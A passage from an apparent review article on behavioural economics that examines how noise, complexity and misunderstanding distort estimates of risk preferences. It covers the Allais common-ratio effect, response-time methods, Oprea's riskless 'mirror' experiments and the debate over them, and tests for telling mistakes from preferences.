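P(A) = P(α is such that U_α(A) > U_α(B))

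The three rules differ most on dominated options. The next table shows how often someone would choose the lower of two chances of winning $100 under each rule, assuming a slip rate of 5%, a precision of 10 and a utility of 1 for $100.

| Rule | Takes a 40% chance over 50% | Takes a 10% chance over 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant slip | 5% | 5% |
| Noise in the utility difference | 27% | 0.03% |
| Varying preferences | 0% | 0% |

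People sometimes choose dominated options. In one of Enke and Shubatt's examples, 4% turned down a sure $2 for a gamble that could pay $1.50 at most. Varying preferences cannot explain even one such choice, so a researcher who uses that rule has to allow for slips as well. The logit allows for these choices, but 27% seems far too many when the comparison is so obvious. All three rules also imply that most people will choose the better option, so none of them can explain why most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents chose the worse marble lottery when the description hid that it was worse.

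The logit can also wrongly predict that extremely cautious people will choose between a safe and a risky option at random, as Belzil and Jagelka (2024) describe in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*. Suppose people choose between a sure $20 and an even chance of $10 or $35. For someone whose utility is −1/x, the sure amount is better by 0.0143. For someone far more cautious, whose utility is −1/(3x³), it is better by only 0.00013, because this function is nearly flat at these amounts. With a precision of 100 for both, the logit predicts that the first person takes the sure $20 81% of the time and the more cautious one 50.3% of the time. One remedy is to divide each difference by the gap in utility between the best and worst amounts in the question. The differences become 0.20 and 0.40, so the more cautious person is now more likely than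 the first to take the sure $20.

### How noise imitates the Allais paradox

In the common-ratio problem, A is a sure amount and B is a chance of winning a larger prize. C and D offer the same prizes as A and B, respectively, but with each probability of winning divided by the same number. Anyone who follows expected utility theory and prefers A to B also prefers C to D.

An expected-utility maximizer with a precision of 1 who prefers A to B by 2 units of utility chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or 88%. Dividing the probabilities by four cuts the gap to 0.5, so she chooses C with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62%. If her errors on the two questions are independent, her answers combine as follows.

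| | Chooses C | Chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses A** | 55% | 33% |
| **Chooses B** | 7% | 5% |

She chooses A with D, the Allais pattern, in 33% of cases and the reverse in 7%, although her underlying preference violates no axiom. An experimenter who expected random errors to go both ways equally often would wrongly conclude that she violates independence. That expectation is reasonable only if the utility gap between the options is the same in both questions, as it was in Camerer's two pairs.

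Noise can also produce the reverse pattern. If she preferred B to A by 2 units, she would choose B with C in 33% of cases and A with D in 7%. Experimenters usually choose amounts for which most people prefer the sure payment, so noise tends to exaggerate the Allais pattern.

This problem disappears under the other two rules. A person with a constant slip rate of 12% chooses A 88% of the time and C 88% of the time, and the two conflicting patterns each appear in about 11% of cases. Varying preferences also give equal rates, because dividing the probabilities never changes which option is better under a given α. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) argues that varying preferences are the proper way to add randomness to expected utility theory, since a logit chooser's rates of choice already violate a version of independence.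 That argument is theoretical, however, and psychologists have repeatedly found that people make more errors when two options are close in value, as the logit assumes.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore recommend a test that works under either assumption. It counts a violation only if most people choose A and most also choose D. The woman in the example passes because she chooses C more than half the time. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents fail because most of them chose A and most also chose D.

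In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2023) collected 143 experimental designs and found the standard effect in 59% of them and the reverse in 10.5%. Using the stricter test, Echenique and Tserenjigmid count 41% and 7%.

Even the stricter test can give the wrong answer if it treats a mixed group as one person. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer A and C. They always choose A, but find the second question so confusing that they choose C only half the time. The other third always choose B and D. Two thirds of the group will then choose A and two thirds will choose D, even though nobody's preferences violate independence.

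### Asking for two valuations

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking for amounts instead of choices. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, the two questions would be:

- What sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000?
- What amount, with a 25% chance of winning it, is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000?

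An expected-utility maximizer gives the same answer to both questions, whatever her attitude to risk. Someone with a real common-ratio preference gives a higher answer to the second. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates for prospect theory, for example, the answers would be about 2,270 and 3,530. Since 3,000 is between them, someone with these preferences would take a sure 3,000 in the first choice and the chance of 4,000 in the second.

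McGranaghan and her coauthors asked 900 people online paired questions of this kind and found no systematic common-ratio preference. Individuals differed a good deal, and those whose valuations showed the preference were more likely to show the effect in their choices. The same participants also made ordinary choices, which the researchers used to show that noise can produce the effect in people who don't have the preference.

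If the error affects utility, as in the logit, comparing average valuations gives biased results for anyone who is not risk neutral. Suppose that a person's utility is the square root of the amount and B is an 80% chance of $25. B has an expected utility of 4, so it is worth $16 to her. If her judgment of that utility is 0.2 too low or 0.2 too high, equally often, she names $14.44 or $17.64, which average $16.04. In the second question, all the utilities are a quarter as large, so the same error is four times as large relative to them. She names $10.24 or $23.04, which average $16.64. Her averages differ even though her preferences satisfy independence.

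Here the bias is towards the Allais pattern, so it would not hide a real effect, but the bias reverses if her errors in the first question are large enough. It is safer to count how often the second answer is higher than the first, which in the example is half the time, as it should be. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that this count can also mislead if the errors in the two answers are related in certain ways. Price lists can also pull answers towards the centre of the list, which is another reason not to assume that errors in valuations are symmetric.

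The amounts and probabilities that experimenters chose may explain more of the disagreement than the format does. Earlier experimenters mostly used sure amounts worth 75–100% of the gamble's average payout, while McGranaghan and her coauthors used a wider range. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated that a person who follows prospect theory would show the common-ratio pattern in only 10.5% of 3,645 versions of the problem. In the others, one option was so much better that the change in probabilities would not reverse her choice. When they applied their strict test to McGranaghan's choice data, they found the effect in 10% of the experiments and the reverse in another 10%.

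In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) have since mapped preferences across a wider range of amounts and probabilities. They report regularities that neither expected utility nor its leading alternatives can explain, so their earlier result is poor evidence that expected utility describes people well.

### Using response times

People usually choose faster when they have a stronger preference. In 2021 Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer showed how to use response times to separate preferences from noise without assuming a particular utility function or distribution of errors.

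Choice frequencies alone can mislead when errors are lopsided. Suppose someone prefers B to A by 0.5 units, but her mood adds 1 unit in favour of A 80% of the time and 4 units in favour of B the other 20%. These errors average out to zero, yet she chooses A 80% of the time. A seems better by only 0.5 units when she chooses it, while B seems better by 4.5 units when she chooses B. Since people tend to choose faster when the difference seems larger, her choices of A should be slow and her choices of B fast. A researcher who only counts choices would miss this.

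Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer infer a preference for A only if

P(A) × F_A(t) ≥ P(B) × F_B(t) for every time t

where F_A(t) is the share of her choices of A that took no longer than t, and F_B(t) is the same for B. In other words, if the researcher sorts all her answers from fastest to slowest and counts down the list, A must never fall behind B. The lopsided chooser fails, because her fastest answers are all for B. If the condition fails, the researcher draws no conclusion, since different assumptions about the errors would imply different preferences.

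In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* (2024), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues applied the method to 115 students in Zurich. The students answered each question 11 times, with other questions in between. They gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases, but the condition identified a preference in 89%.

Among students whose preferences were identified in both questions of a common-ratio problem, 9–14% preferred the riskier gamble when the alternative was a sure payment, and 52–65% preferred it after the probabilities were scaled down. In two of three problems modelled on Allais's original pair, the share preferring the riskier gamble rose from just over a third to just over half. In the other, it barely changed.

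This is good evidence that noise does not explain the whole common-ratio effect, at least for questions like these. The evidence depends on two assumptions, that errors average to zero and that stronger preferences produce faster answers. Someone who answers fast out of habit violates the second assumption. With only 11 answers to a question, a few unusually fast ones can also determine whether the condition holds.

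### False risk aversion and false risk seeking

Noise can distort estimates of risk attitude too, usually because people make more errors on some questions than on others. Suppose a man cares only about average payouts. He first chooses between a sure amount and a gamble whose payouts vary little, then between a sure amount and a gamble whose payouts vary widely. Both times, the better option pays $2 more on average, but he finds the second choice harder, so his precision falls from 1 to 0.25.

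| Which option is better | Takes the gamble with a small spread | Takes the gamble with a large spread |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble, by $2 | 88% | 62% |
| The sure amount, by $2 | 12% | 38% |

A researcher who asks only questions of the first kind, and assumes that the chooser's precision is constant, will conclude that the chooser dislikes risk, because he takes the riskier gamble less often. A researcher who asks only questions of the second kind will conclude that the chooser likes risk. If he really disliked risk, the percentage would fall in both rows.

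Enke and Shubatt found the same thing in real choices. They fitted the utility function x^α to 2,678 questions that offered a sure amount or a gamble without losses. Using only the questions where the gamble had the higher expected value, they estimated an α of 0.77, which implies risk aversion. Using only those where the sure amount was higher, they estimated 1.04, which implies a slight taste for risk. Most experimenters ask questions of the first kind, so published estimates may overstate how much people dislike small risks.

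Such errors can also create false differences between groups. Some economists had found that people with lower cognitive ability were more averse to risk. Andersson, Holm, Tyran and Wengström suspected that these people just made more mistakes. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability: Preferences or Noise?* (2016), they gave a large sample of Danes different sets of questions, designed so that random answers would look like risk aversion in some sets and risk seeking in others. The correlation between ability and risk aversion was negative or positive depending on the questions, and they concluded that ability was related to random choice rather than to risk preferences.

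If a person's preferences imply the safer option in two rows of a ten-row list, but she slips in a quarter of all rows, she will choose it 2 × 0.75 + 8 × 0.25 = 3.5 times on average and look more cautious than she is. If her preferences imply it in eight rows of another ten-row list, she will choose it 6.5 times on average and look bolder than she is. Someone with the same preferences who slips less often will look less cautious than her on the first list and more cautious on the second.

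Belzil and Jagelka estimated the size of the bias with 55 choices made by each of 1,224 Canadian high school seniors. In their model, a student first decides whether a question is worth the effort. If it is, she chooses according to her preferences, which vary a little from question to question. If not, she picks at random. With π as the probability that she makes the effort and P*(A) as the probability that she would then choose A,

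P(A) = π × P*(A) + (1 − π)/2

The students answered two types of price list. The simpler type had an obvious pattern and began and ended with easy questions. The median student was 30% more likely to make enough effort on this type than on the more complex one. Leaving effort out of the model changed the median student's estimated risk aversion by about 50% on the complex lists but made little difference on the simple ones. The direction of the bias depended on both the list and the student's attitude to risk.

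The 50% figure comes from comparing two models, since nobody knows the students' real preferences. It depends on the assumption that students who make no effort choose each option half the time, but some may always tick the first box. The general result is still plausible, because the two models nearly agree on the easy questions and disagree on the hard ones. Belzil and Jagelka also found that once they included effort, it hardly mattered whether they added the remaining noise to the utility difference or to the preferences themselves.

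Some economists attribute much more to noise. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) asked people what they would pay for gambles and explained every departure from risk-neutral bidding as a sensible adjustment people make to their own imprecise perception. If this explanation is right, utility functions fitted to such bids describe people's perception rather than their preferences.

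### Letting precision vary with complexity

A researcher seldom has enough answers to estimate a separate precision for every question. Enke and Shubatt instead make the precision η depend on complexity:

η = η₀ + η₁/c

Here c is a version of their complexity index that leaves out how close the options are in expected value, because the logit already accounts for that. The researcher estimates η₀ and η₁ together with the utility function. If η₀ is 0 and η₁ is 2, a question with a c of 2 has a precision of 1 and one with a c of 8 has a precision of 0.25, as in the example of the man who cares only about averages.

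Enke and Shubatt compared several models of how often people chose each option in 10,923 questions.

| Model | Fixed precision | Precision varies with complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 46% | 60% |
| Full prospect theory | 58% | 69% |

Letting precision vary in the expected-value model increased the share of variation in choice rates it explained by 14 percentage points and required one extra parameter. Prospect theory with fixed precision increased that share by 12 points and required five extra parameters. Prospect theory still adds 9 points once precision varies, so accounting for complexity does not make prospect theory unnecessary.

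Comparing the models by number of parameters slightly favors the complexity model, because the count leaves out the several coefficients in its index. However, Enke and Shubatt estimated those coefficients from a separate experiment with right and wrong answers, not from these choices. The pattern of prediction errors also supports their explanation. With a fixed precision, prospect theory predicted too few choices of the better option on easy questions and too many on hard ones, and varying the precision almost eliminated these errors.

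A more serious objection is that these models assume everybody has the same preferences. When two gambles are very different, people with different tastes will disagree more, and choices will be closer to an even split even if nobody makes a mistake. The models treat this disagreement as low precision. People also contradict themselves more on complex questions, which disagreement between people cannot explain, but some of the 14 points may still come from differences in taste. A researcher with enough answers from each person can reduce the problem by estimating each person's preferences separately.

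Varying the precision also works only if the researcher can tell noise from taste, which requires some questions where the complex gamble is the better deal and some where it is the worse one, as in the two rows of the earlier table. Models of human comparisons in AI training usually use a single precision, which can lead to the same error.

### Checking the estimates

Before collecting any answers, a researcher can test her method by simulating the choices of people with known preferences and checking whether it recovers those preferences. Echenique and Tserenjigmid compared two tests of expected utility on choices simulated from prospect theory with added noise, so a good test should have rejected expected utility. One test allowed for any pattern that errors could produce in a mixed group of expected-utility maximizers. This protects against false alarms, but the test rejected expected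 utility in only 3 of 10,000 simulations, while their own majority test rejected it in 9,727.

After fitting a model, the researcher should test it on choices she left out of the estimation. She should preferably leave out whole questions, including some with unfamiliar amounts or more outcomes. Leaving out only a few repeats of each question makes the test too easy, because the model has already used the person's other answers to that question. Belzil and Jagelka went further and predicted choices in a different task, where students picked from several gambles at once. Their estimates of risk aversion from the two-option questions predicted the students' choices, and their estimates of effort predicted how noisy those choices were.

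Even a good model can score low when people choose inconsistently. The reversal rate in Spicer and colleagues' first experiment implies that someone who knew each person's exact chance of choosing each option could still predict at most about 89% of the answers. A model that gets 85% right would be close to that limit, while one that gets 65% right would have a lot of room to improve.

The researcher should also check the model's predicted probabilities. If the model predicts that people will choose the safer option 62% of the time in a group of questions, about 62% of their answers should be the safer option. She can repeat this check separately for easy and hard questions, and for questions where the gamble is the better or the worse deal. A model with a fixed precision can match the average across all questions but still be wrong in each of these groups.

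Finally, she can refit the utility function with a different rule for errors. If the estimate of risk aversion changes a lot, the answers do not determine it well, and she should report the range of estimates. Predictive accuracy alone may not show which rule is right. The person with lopsided moods prefers B, but a model in which she prefers A could correctly predict that she will choose A 80% of the time.

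## Telling mistakes from preferences

A good rule for errors lets a researcher separate a person's random slips from her stable tendencies, but a stable tendency can also be a mistake. Suppose a woman always prices a 10% chance of $25 at $5.50, although it pays only $2.50 on average, and a man who buys on her behalf can get it for $5. He should buy it if she enjoys long shots, but he would be wasting her money if she has misjudged what the gamble is worth to her. Her prices are the same in both cases, so he needs other evidence. Economists have proposed several kinds and still disagree about how much each kind can show.

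### Gambles with the risk removed

If the woman's high price comes from her attitude to risk, it should disappear when there is no risk. Oprea (2024) tested this in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, using imaginary boxes of money. To value a 10% chance of $25, a participant saw 100 boxes, 10 with $25 inside and 90 empty, and knew that the computer would open one at random and pay her what it contained. She also valued what Oprea calls the gamble's mirror, which used the same 100 boxes but paid the total in all of them divided by 100. The mirror always pays $2.50, so anyone who values it at more or less than that is making an error, whatever her attitude to risk.

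Oprea recruited 184 people online, who each valued 12 gambles and the 12 matching mirrors. In ten of the gambles, they could win or lose $25, with chances between 10% and 90%, and Oprea used price lists to measure their values. The other two tested loss aversion. In one of these, people chose between nothing and a set of boxes, half holding a gain and half a $10 loss. If the gain is $16, the mirror pays a sure (16 − 10)/2 = $3, so nobody should turn it down.

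People made the same errors with mirrors that are thought to come from risk in gambles. They overvalued the mirrors of unlikely gains and undervalued those of likely ones, and did the reverse with losses. This fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in gambles. They also demanded gains larger than the loss before accepting mixed mirrors, and this apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong as in gambles. Participants who showed these patterns more strongly in gambles also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of participants showed the patterns in gambles but not in mirrors.

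Hard arithmetic does not seem to explain the results, which hardly changed when Oprea used 4 boxes instead of 100. The incentives and the participants mattered more. Among 113 students who could earn five times as much, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in gambles, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

Oprea concluded that people use shortcuts to value anything with many parts, and that these shortcuts produce much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk. He argued that policymakers should therefore not accommodate these patterns when judging what is good for people. On this view, the man should not pay $5 for the gamble.

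### Did people understand the mirrors?

In *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, Wu (2025) announced a reanalysis he wrote with Banki, Simonsohn and Walatka. They examined the questions Oprea used to teach participants the payment rules. One set described 50 boxes with $16 and 50 empty ones, and asked how likely a participant was to receive $16, $8, $4 or nothing. For the mirror, which pays the boxes' average value, the correct answer is $8 for certain. Across Oprea's experiments, 75% of participants got at least one question wrong. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and gambles as prospect theory predicts.

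Simonsohn described further signs of confusion on the blog Data Colada. In Oprea's experiments, 21% of participants valued a strictly worse option more highly, such as a 10% chance of $25 over a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments of this kind. He also pointed out that careless answers alone can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts.

Careless answers have the same effect on a group's average as the pull to the centre of a price list. Suppose three quarters of a group value mirrors correctly and the rest pick a random amount between $0 and $25. The group's average values for the mirrors of a 10% and a 90% chance will be $5 and $20 instead of the correct $2.50 and $22.50, but the medians will be correct. People who are careless with mirrors will probably be careless with gambles too, which would help explain the correlation between the two.

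Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that their result depends on using the median. The median is correct as long as fewer than half of the answers are too high and fewer than half are too low, even if nearly all the errors go the same way. Among people who had answered every question correctly, the average values of mirrors still differed from the correct ones in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about 75% of the errors went that way. Simonsohn (2025) defended medians in *"Complexity" 2* against the charge that they were unstable and unrepresentative. Oprea then wrote in *Reply to Data Colada* that the median is a fine statistic but hides the asymmetry in these errors.

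The asymmetry is weaker evidence than it looks. On a list from $0 to $25, 90% of the possible values for the mirror of a 10% chance are too high, as are 75% for the mirror of a 25% chance. For gains with a 90% or 75% chance, the same shares are too low. People who answered at random would therefore err in the direction prospect theory predicts at least three quarters of the time on these mirrors, which is about what Oprea found.

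Oprea has a better argument about the wrong answers to his questions. He thinks the people who made more errors were unwilling to put in much effort, and that people who save effort use the shortcuts he proposes. Participants received feedback and had to correct each wrong answer before going on, and their error rate fell by more than half by the end of the questions. Those who made more errors also showed stronger patterns when valuing gambles. If they had merely mistaken mirrors for gambles, their values for real gambles should have been normal.

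Both sides now describe people who did not think hard enough to value a set of boxes, which Oprea calls a response to complexity and Simonsohn calls measurement error. Either way, a high price from such a person is poor evidence that she likes long shots. They still disagree about participants in earlier experiments. Simonsohn argues that those participants were much less confused, so Oprea's experiment cannot show that their answers were mistakes too.

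Other experimenters have used mirrors with mixed results. According to Data Colada, Wu found that in direct choices people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were gambles, but not when the options were mirrors. Careless answers cannot explain this, because in direct choices carelessness only moves the results towards an even split. But Oprea cites an experiment by Vieider in which direct choices between mirrors were nearly identical to those between gambles. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 such boxes, and that the rest valued mirrors much closer to the correct amounts. That 55% is so far above Simonsohn's 21% that the two figures probably measure different things.

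### If people do the same without risk

Prospect theory could still be right even if everyone valued mirrors and gambles alike. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general principles of perception. For example, people notice changes in brightness or temperature more than absolute levels, and Kahneman and Tversky expected them to respond to money in the same way, with or without risk. Nor did they think the resulting choices were sensible; in 1979 they warned that departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences".

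Wakker traces much of the confusion to the word "preference". Oprea uses it only for the ranking that should guide decisions about a person's welfare, while most economists mean revealed preference. The woman who pays $5.50 for a 10% chance of $25 prefers the gamble to $5 in the economists' sense, but perhaps not in Oprea's. In an earlier *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denies that he wanted to reject prospect theory, which he regards as a description of behaviour that leaves its causes open.

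Someone who thinks probability weighting is a mistake can use prospect theory to correct people's answers, as Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed in 2001. Take the traveller who found Bangkok as good as a 75% chance of Cardiff, which put Bangkok's utility at 0.75. If she weights probabilities like the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, she treats a 75% chance as 0.57, so Bangkok's utility is also 0.57. This can change what an adviser should choose for her. The correction lowers the value of an 80% chance of Bangkok from 0.6 to 0.8 × 0.57 = 0.46, which is less than the 0.5 for an even chance of Cardiff.

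However, the adviser has to be right about the cause of her error. Suppose instead that she answered from a list of probabilities, and the middle of the list, 50%, pulled her answer with the 30% weight used earlier for price lists. Without the pull she would have said 86%, since 0.7 × 86 + 0.3 × 50 is about 75, and the utility of Bangkok would be 0.86. This correction raises her answer of 75%, whereas the earlier one lowered it.

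### Doubt as a sign of error

Another way to look for mistakes is to ask people how sure they are of their choices. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Enke and Graeber studied people's doubt about whether they had chosen the option they preferred. In one later version of the question, people say how certain they are, as a percentage, that their choice was best given their preferences and what they knew.

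Psychologists have compared confidence with performance since 1884, mostly in perceptual tasks with a right answer, and less confident people often do worse. A choice between gambles usually has no right answer, so economists hoped to use low confidence as a sign of a mistake. Enke and Graeber also linked doubt to responding too little when a question changes. The woman with the $5.50 price would do this if she priced a 90% chance of $25 at $19.50, because her price would rise by only $14 while the average payout rose by $20. If the people whose prices change least also report the most doubt, uncertainty is a more natural explanation than a taste for long shots combined with a distaste for near-certainties.

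Enke, Graeber and Oprea made a similar argument about choices between earlier and later payments. According to their abstract, which Marginal Revolution posted as *Complexity and time* (2023), extreme impatience and other anomalies were highly correlated with cognitive uncertainty and inconsistent choices. The anomalies also appeared when people valued immediate payments that a formula reduced step by step, so time could not be the reason.

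People can be sure of a choice they have misunderstood, so high confidence is weak evidence that the choice reflects their preferences. Low confidence could still be useful if it reliably identified choices that people would have made differently with more skill or care.

### Three checks on the same choices

In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested low confidence and riskless matches against an older method, checking whether people understood the question. They call a choice improvable if a planner who knew the person's own aims, had the same information and made no errors would choose differently. An improvable choice can still be sensible. Someone who compares gambles by glancing at the top prizes may save effort that is worth more to them than the money they give up, even though an adviser with a calculator could pick a better gamble for them.

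A planner acting on a person's behalf starts with all of that person's choices and removes those that show signs of error. Economists call the remaining choices, which the planner treats as evidence of what the person wants, the welfare-relevant domain. A check can justify removing a choice, but the choices that remain may still be mistaken because each check detects only some errors. Bernheim and colleagues therefore worry more about checks that remove good choices, and so override what the person wants, than about checks that miss errors, which other checks may find.

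One approach is to look for errors in how people understand their options and how they pick the best one, but not in their aims. If a man knows everything sugary drinks will do to his health and still thinks they are worth it, no further fact can show that he is wrong.

In the main experiment, 999 people recruited online made choices such as $14 for sure or a 50% chance of $30. The sure amount was $1 below the gamble's average payout in about half of the questions and $1 above it in the rest, so someone who cared only about averages would take it about half the time. People took it about three quarters of the time. In other questions, both chances were a fifth as large, and the share choosing the safer option was about 15 percentage points lower, which is the usual common-ratio effect.

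To check understanding, Bernheim and colleagues asked people to fill in a table with the chance and payment for every colour of ticket in a bag. People made an error in 11% of the tables for gambles. A separate group rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100, and 11% of the ratings were below 50. The next table compares the choices each check would remove with those it would keep.

| | Took the sure amount | Common-ratio effect |
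|---|---|---|
| Table correct | 75% | 15 points |
| Table wrong | 67% | 8 points |
| Confidence of 50 or more | 78% | 19 points |
| Confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 points |

People who understood the question were more cautious than those who did not, so misunderstanding does not explain the caution. People were also less confident in their risky choices. If low confidence is a sign of error, then those risky choices were mistakes, and a planner who removes them will find the remaining choices more cautious overall.

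The same people also answered riskless versions of the questions. They might choose between $14 and a payment written as 0.5 × $30, which is a sure $15. In these versions, 64% chose the plain amount, although it was larger only half the time. The share choosing that option fell by 14 points in the versions with a fifth of each amount, where both payments were written as formulas. A planner who sees the same pattern in the riskless choices and the gambles, and treats it as a shared error, would therefore remove the caution and the common-ratio effect that the confidence check leaves in. The same woman would appear very cautious under the confidence check, but under the riskless comparison she would appear to want the highest average payment.

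### Why people feel unsure

Bernheim and colleagues then asked 600 other people why they had been less than fully confident in their choices, offering eight reasons, each with an example about a man choosing between two social events. Four of the reasons suggest that a choice could be improved: a person may have misread the options, misapplied her own criteria, not thought enough about what she wanted, or used a shortcut she did not trust. The other four do not suggest this: she may see more than one right way to weigh what matters, be unsure how an outcome will feel, worry that the option she chose will turn out badly, or like both options almost equally.

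For gambles, only 22% of cases had a top-rated reason for doubt that suggested the choice could be improved, while 87% had one that did not. These figures add up to more than 100% because people could give several reasons the same rating. The most common top-rated reason, in half of the cases, was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Asking about confidence more precisely, and testing whether people understood the question, changed the figures only to 38% and 81%. In the riskless versions, people blamed misunderstandings and shortcuts much more often, so a confidence rating means different things in different kinds of question.

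People can report low confidence in a choice without having made a serious mistake. Suppose a woman takes a 90% chance of $30 over a sure $26. She has thought it through and would do the same again, but when asked how confident she feels, she thinks of the 10% chance of getting nothing and says 40 out of 100. Her rating reflects doubt about the outcome rather than about her choice. Another woman, who values a gamble at $13.90, chooses between it and a sure $14. She may feel very unsure which to take, but the gamble is worth only 10 cents less to her than the sure amount.

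Removing answers like the first woman's also biases the remaining data, because people have this reason for doubt mainly when they gamble. If someone gambles in 40 of 100 questions and reports low confidence in half of those, a planner who drops the low-confidence answers is left with 20 gambles in 80 choices. That person will appear to gamble 25% of the time instead of 40%.

People may also be wrong about why they were unsure, but anyone who distrusts their explanations can hardly trust the single confidence rating they were explaining. Low confidence may still predict other things, such as a weak response when a question changes, though in Bernheim and colleagues' own gambles the less confident people responded more strongly to such changes.

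### Why riskless questions produce the same pattern

Bernheim and colleagues list six ways a matching pattern can arise in riskless questions, and only some of them suggest that people's choices between gambles are mistakes.

| Why people show the pattern without risk | Would their choices between gambles be improvable? | Support in the data |
|---|---|---|
| They mistake the riskless question for a gamble | No | Yes |
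| They misunderstand both kinds of question in the same way | Yes | No |
| They use the same shortcut in both | Yes | No |
| They avoid arithmetic by treating the riskless options as gambles | No | Possible |
| They make the same calculation errors in both | Yes | No |
| They distrust their own arithmetic and avoid options that need it | No | Possible |

Someone who dislikes risk and thinks that 0.5 × $30 means a 50% chance of $30 will take the $14. She has misread the riskless question, but nothing is wrong with how she chooses between real gambles. People's own tables show that this misreading happened. In 12% of the riskless questions, they described at least one option as risky, and in those cases they chose the plain amount 71% of the time. In the other cases they chose it 53% of the time, close to the correct rate of 50%.

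Bernheim and colleagues also tried to prevent the confusion. In one experiment, they displayed a reminder in a red box that the question involved no risk. In another, with 1,200 people, they used a payment rule like Oprea's, in which a riskless option pays the total on all the tickets divided by 100.

| Experiment | Gambles: took the sure amount | Gambles: common-ratio effect | Riskless: took the plain amount | Riskless: same effect |
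|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points |
| Original questions with reminder | 77% | 14 points | 56% | 8 points |
| Oprea's rule | 78% | 14 points | 60% | 4 points |
| Oprea's rule with reminder | 76% | 10 points | 53% | 2 points |
| Oprea's rule, people with no comprehension errors | 81% | 16 points | 49% | 0 points |

Clearer instructions removed most of the pattern from the riskless questions but left it nearly intact in the gambles. The last row supports Banki and his coauthors, whose comment was still a working paper when Bernheim and colleagues cited it in March 2026. It is also a problem for Oprea's view that comprehension errors mostly reflect low effort. If people who save effort use the same shortcuts everywhere, those without errors should have been less cautious with gambles too, but they were slightly more cautious. Oprea found the opposite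 in his own data, so the result may depend on the participants or the design.

A smaller part of the pattern seems to come from people who understood the riskless questions but did not trust their own calculations. Bernheim and colleagues had 375 people calculate the payments before choosing. When option B paid more, 93% chose it if only option A's payment had to be calculated, but 84% chose it if only B's did. Someone who turns down a larger payment because she may have miscalculated it is avoiding a risk that comes from her own arithmetic.

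These experiments do not show that every pattern in prospect theory reflects a real preference. Bernheim and colleagues used direct choices about gains, and did not test loss aversion or ask people to name prices. Their participants also tended to choose the sure amount, even when the gamble was unlikely to pay. This is hard to reconcile with a strong taste for long shots, and is consistent with the suggestion that price lists inflate the value people place on unlikely prizes. The woman's $5.50 is therefore more doubtful evidence of her preferences than a cautious direct choice would be.

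### What each check can exclude

The check on understanding gives the strongest reason for removing an answer. If a woman thinks a bag contains 50 winning tickets when it contains 10, her choice may still happen to suit her, but the planner has no reason to rely on it. However, the check misses many mistakes. In the riskless questions, where Bernheim and colleagues knew the right answer, people had filled in a correct table for about a quarter of the choices they got wrong. When people faced a gamble against both sure amounts, 6% of the time they took the gamble over the larger amount and then the smaller amount over the gamble. Both tables were correct in three quarters of these contradictions.

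Asking more questions about a gamble does not necessarily help tell mistakes from preferences. Some people do not care about a gamble's average payout, so a planner who removes everyone who gets the average wrong will discard good choices.

The planner should ask a person to explain a low confidence rating before removing her answer. If she says she did not understand the options, he can set the answer aside. If she is worried about bad luck, he should keep it. If she likes both options about equally, he can also keep it, since an error would do her little harm, but he should not treat it as a strong preference.

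A matching pattern in riskless questions is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't justify removing answers by itself. The planner needs to find out whether the person knew there was no risk, and whether she made a mistake that would also affect her choices between gambles. If she says she always wants the highest average payout, but miscalculates the average in the same way in both kinds of question, then her choices between gambles fail by her own standard, and the planner can correct them.

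The man who could buy a 10% chance of $25 for $5 can first ask the woman what the gamble pays and how often. Then he can ask what a sure payment of 10% of $25 is worth to her. If she says $5.50, the same price she gave for the gamble, even though she knows this payment is certain, he should set aside her price for the gamble because she has probably miscalculated both. If she says $2.50 and still chooses the gamble over a sure $5 whenever he offers her both, he has no grounds for overruling her and should buy the gamble.

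## Letting people practise, reflect and revise

A researcher can let someone decide for herself whether an answer was a mistake, by giving her more practice or showing her where her answers conflict. If her choices become more consistent, the later ones may reflect her real preferences, but she may also have settled on an easy rule or be doing what she thinks the researcher wants.

### Practice

Spicer and colleagues asked people the same questions several times. People's choices became more consistent, but they did not choose the gamble with the highest average payout (the highest expected value) more often. In the first experiment, which had four rounds, agreement with expected value fell by about 1.7 percentage points per round, while choices of the gamble less likely to pay the lowest amount rose by about 2.2 points per round. In the second, which had 12 rounds and more varied gambles,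 people increasingly chose the gamble with the better worst outcome, and agreement with expected value hardly changed.

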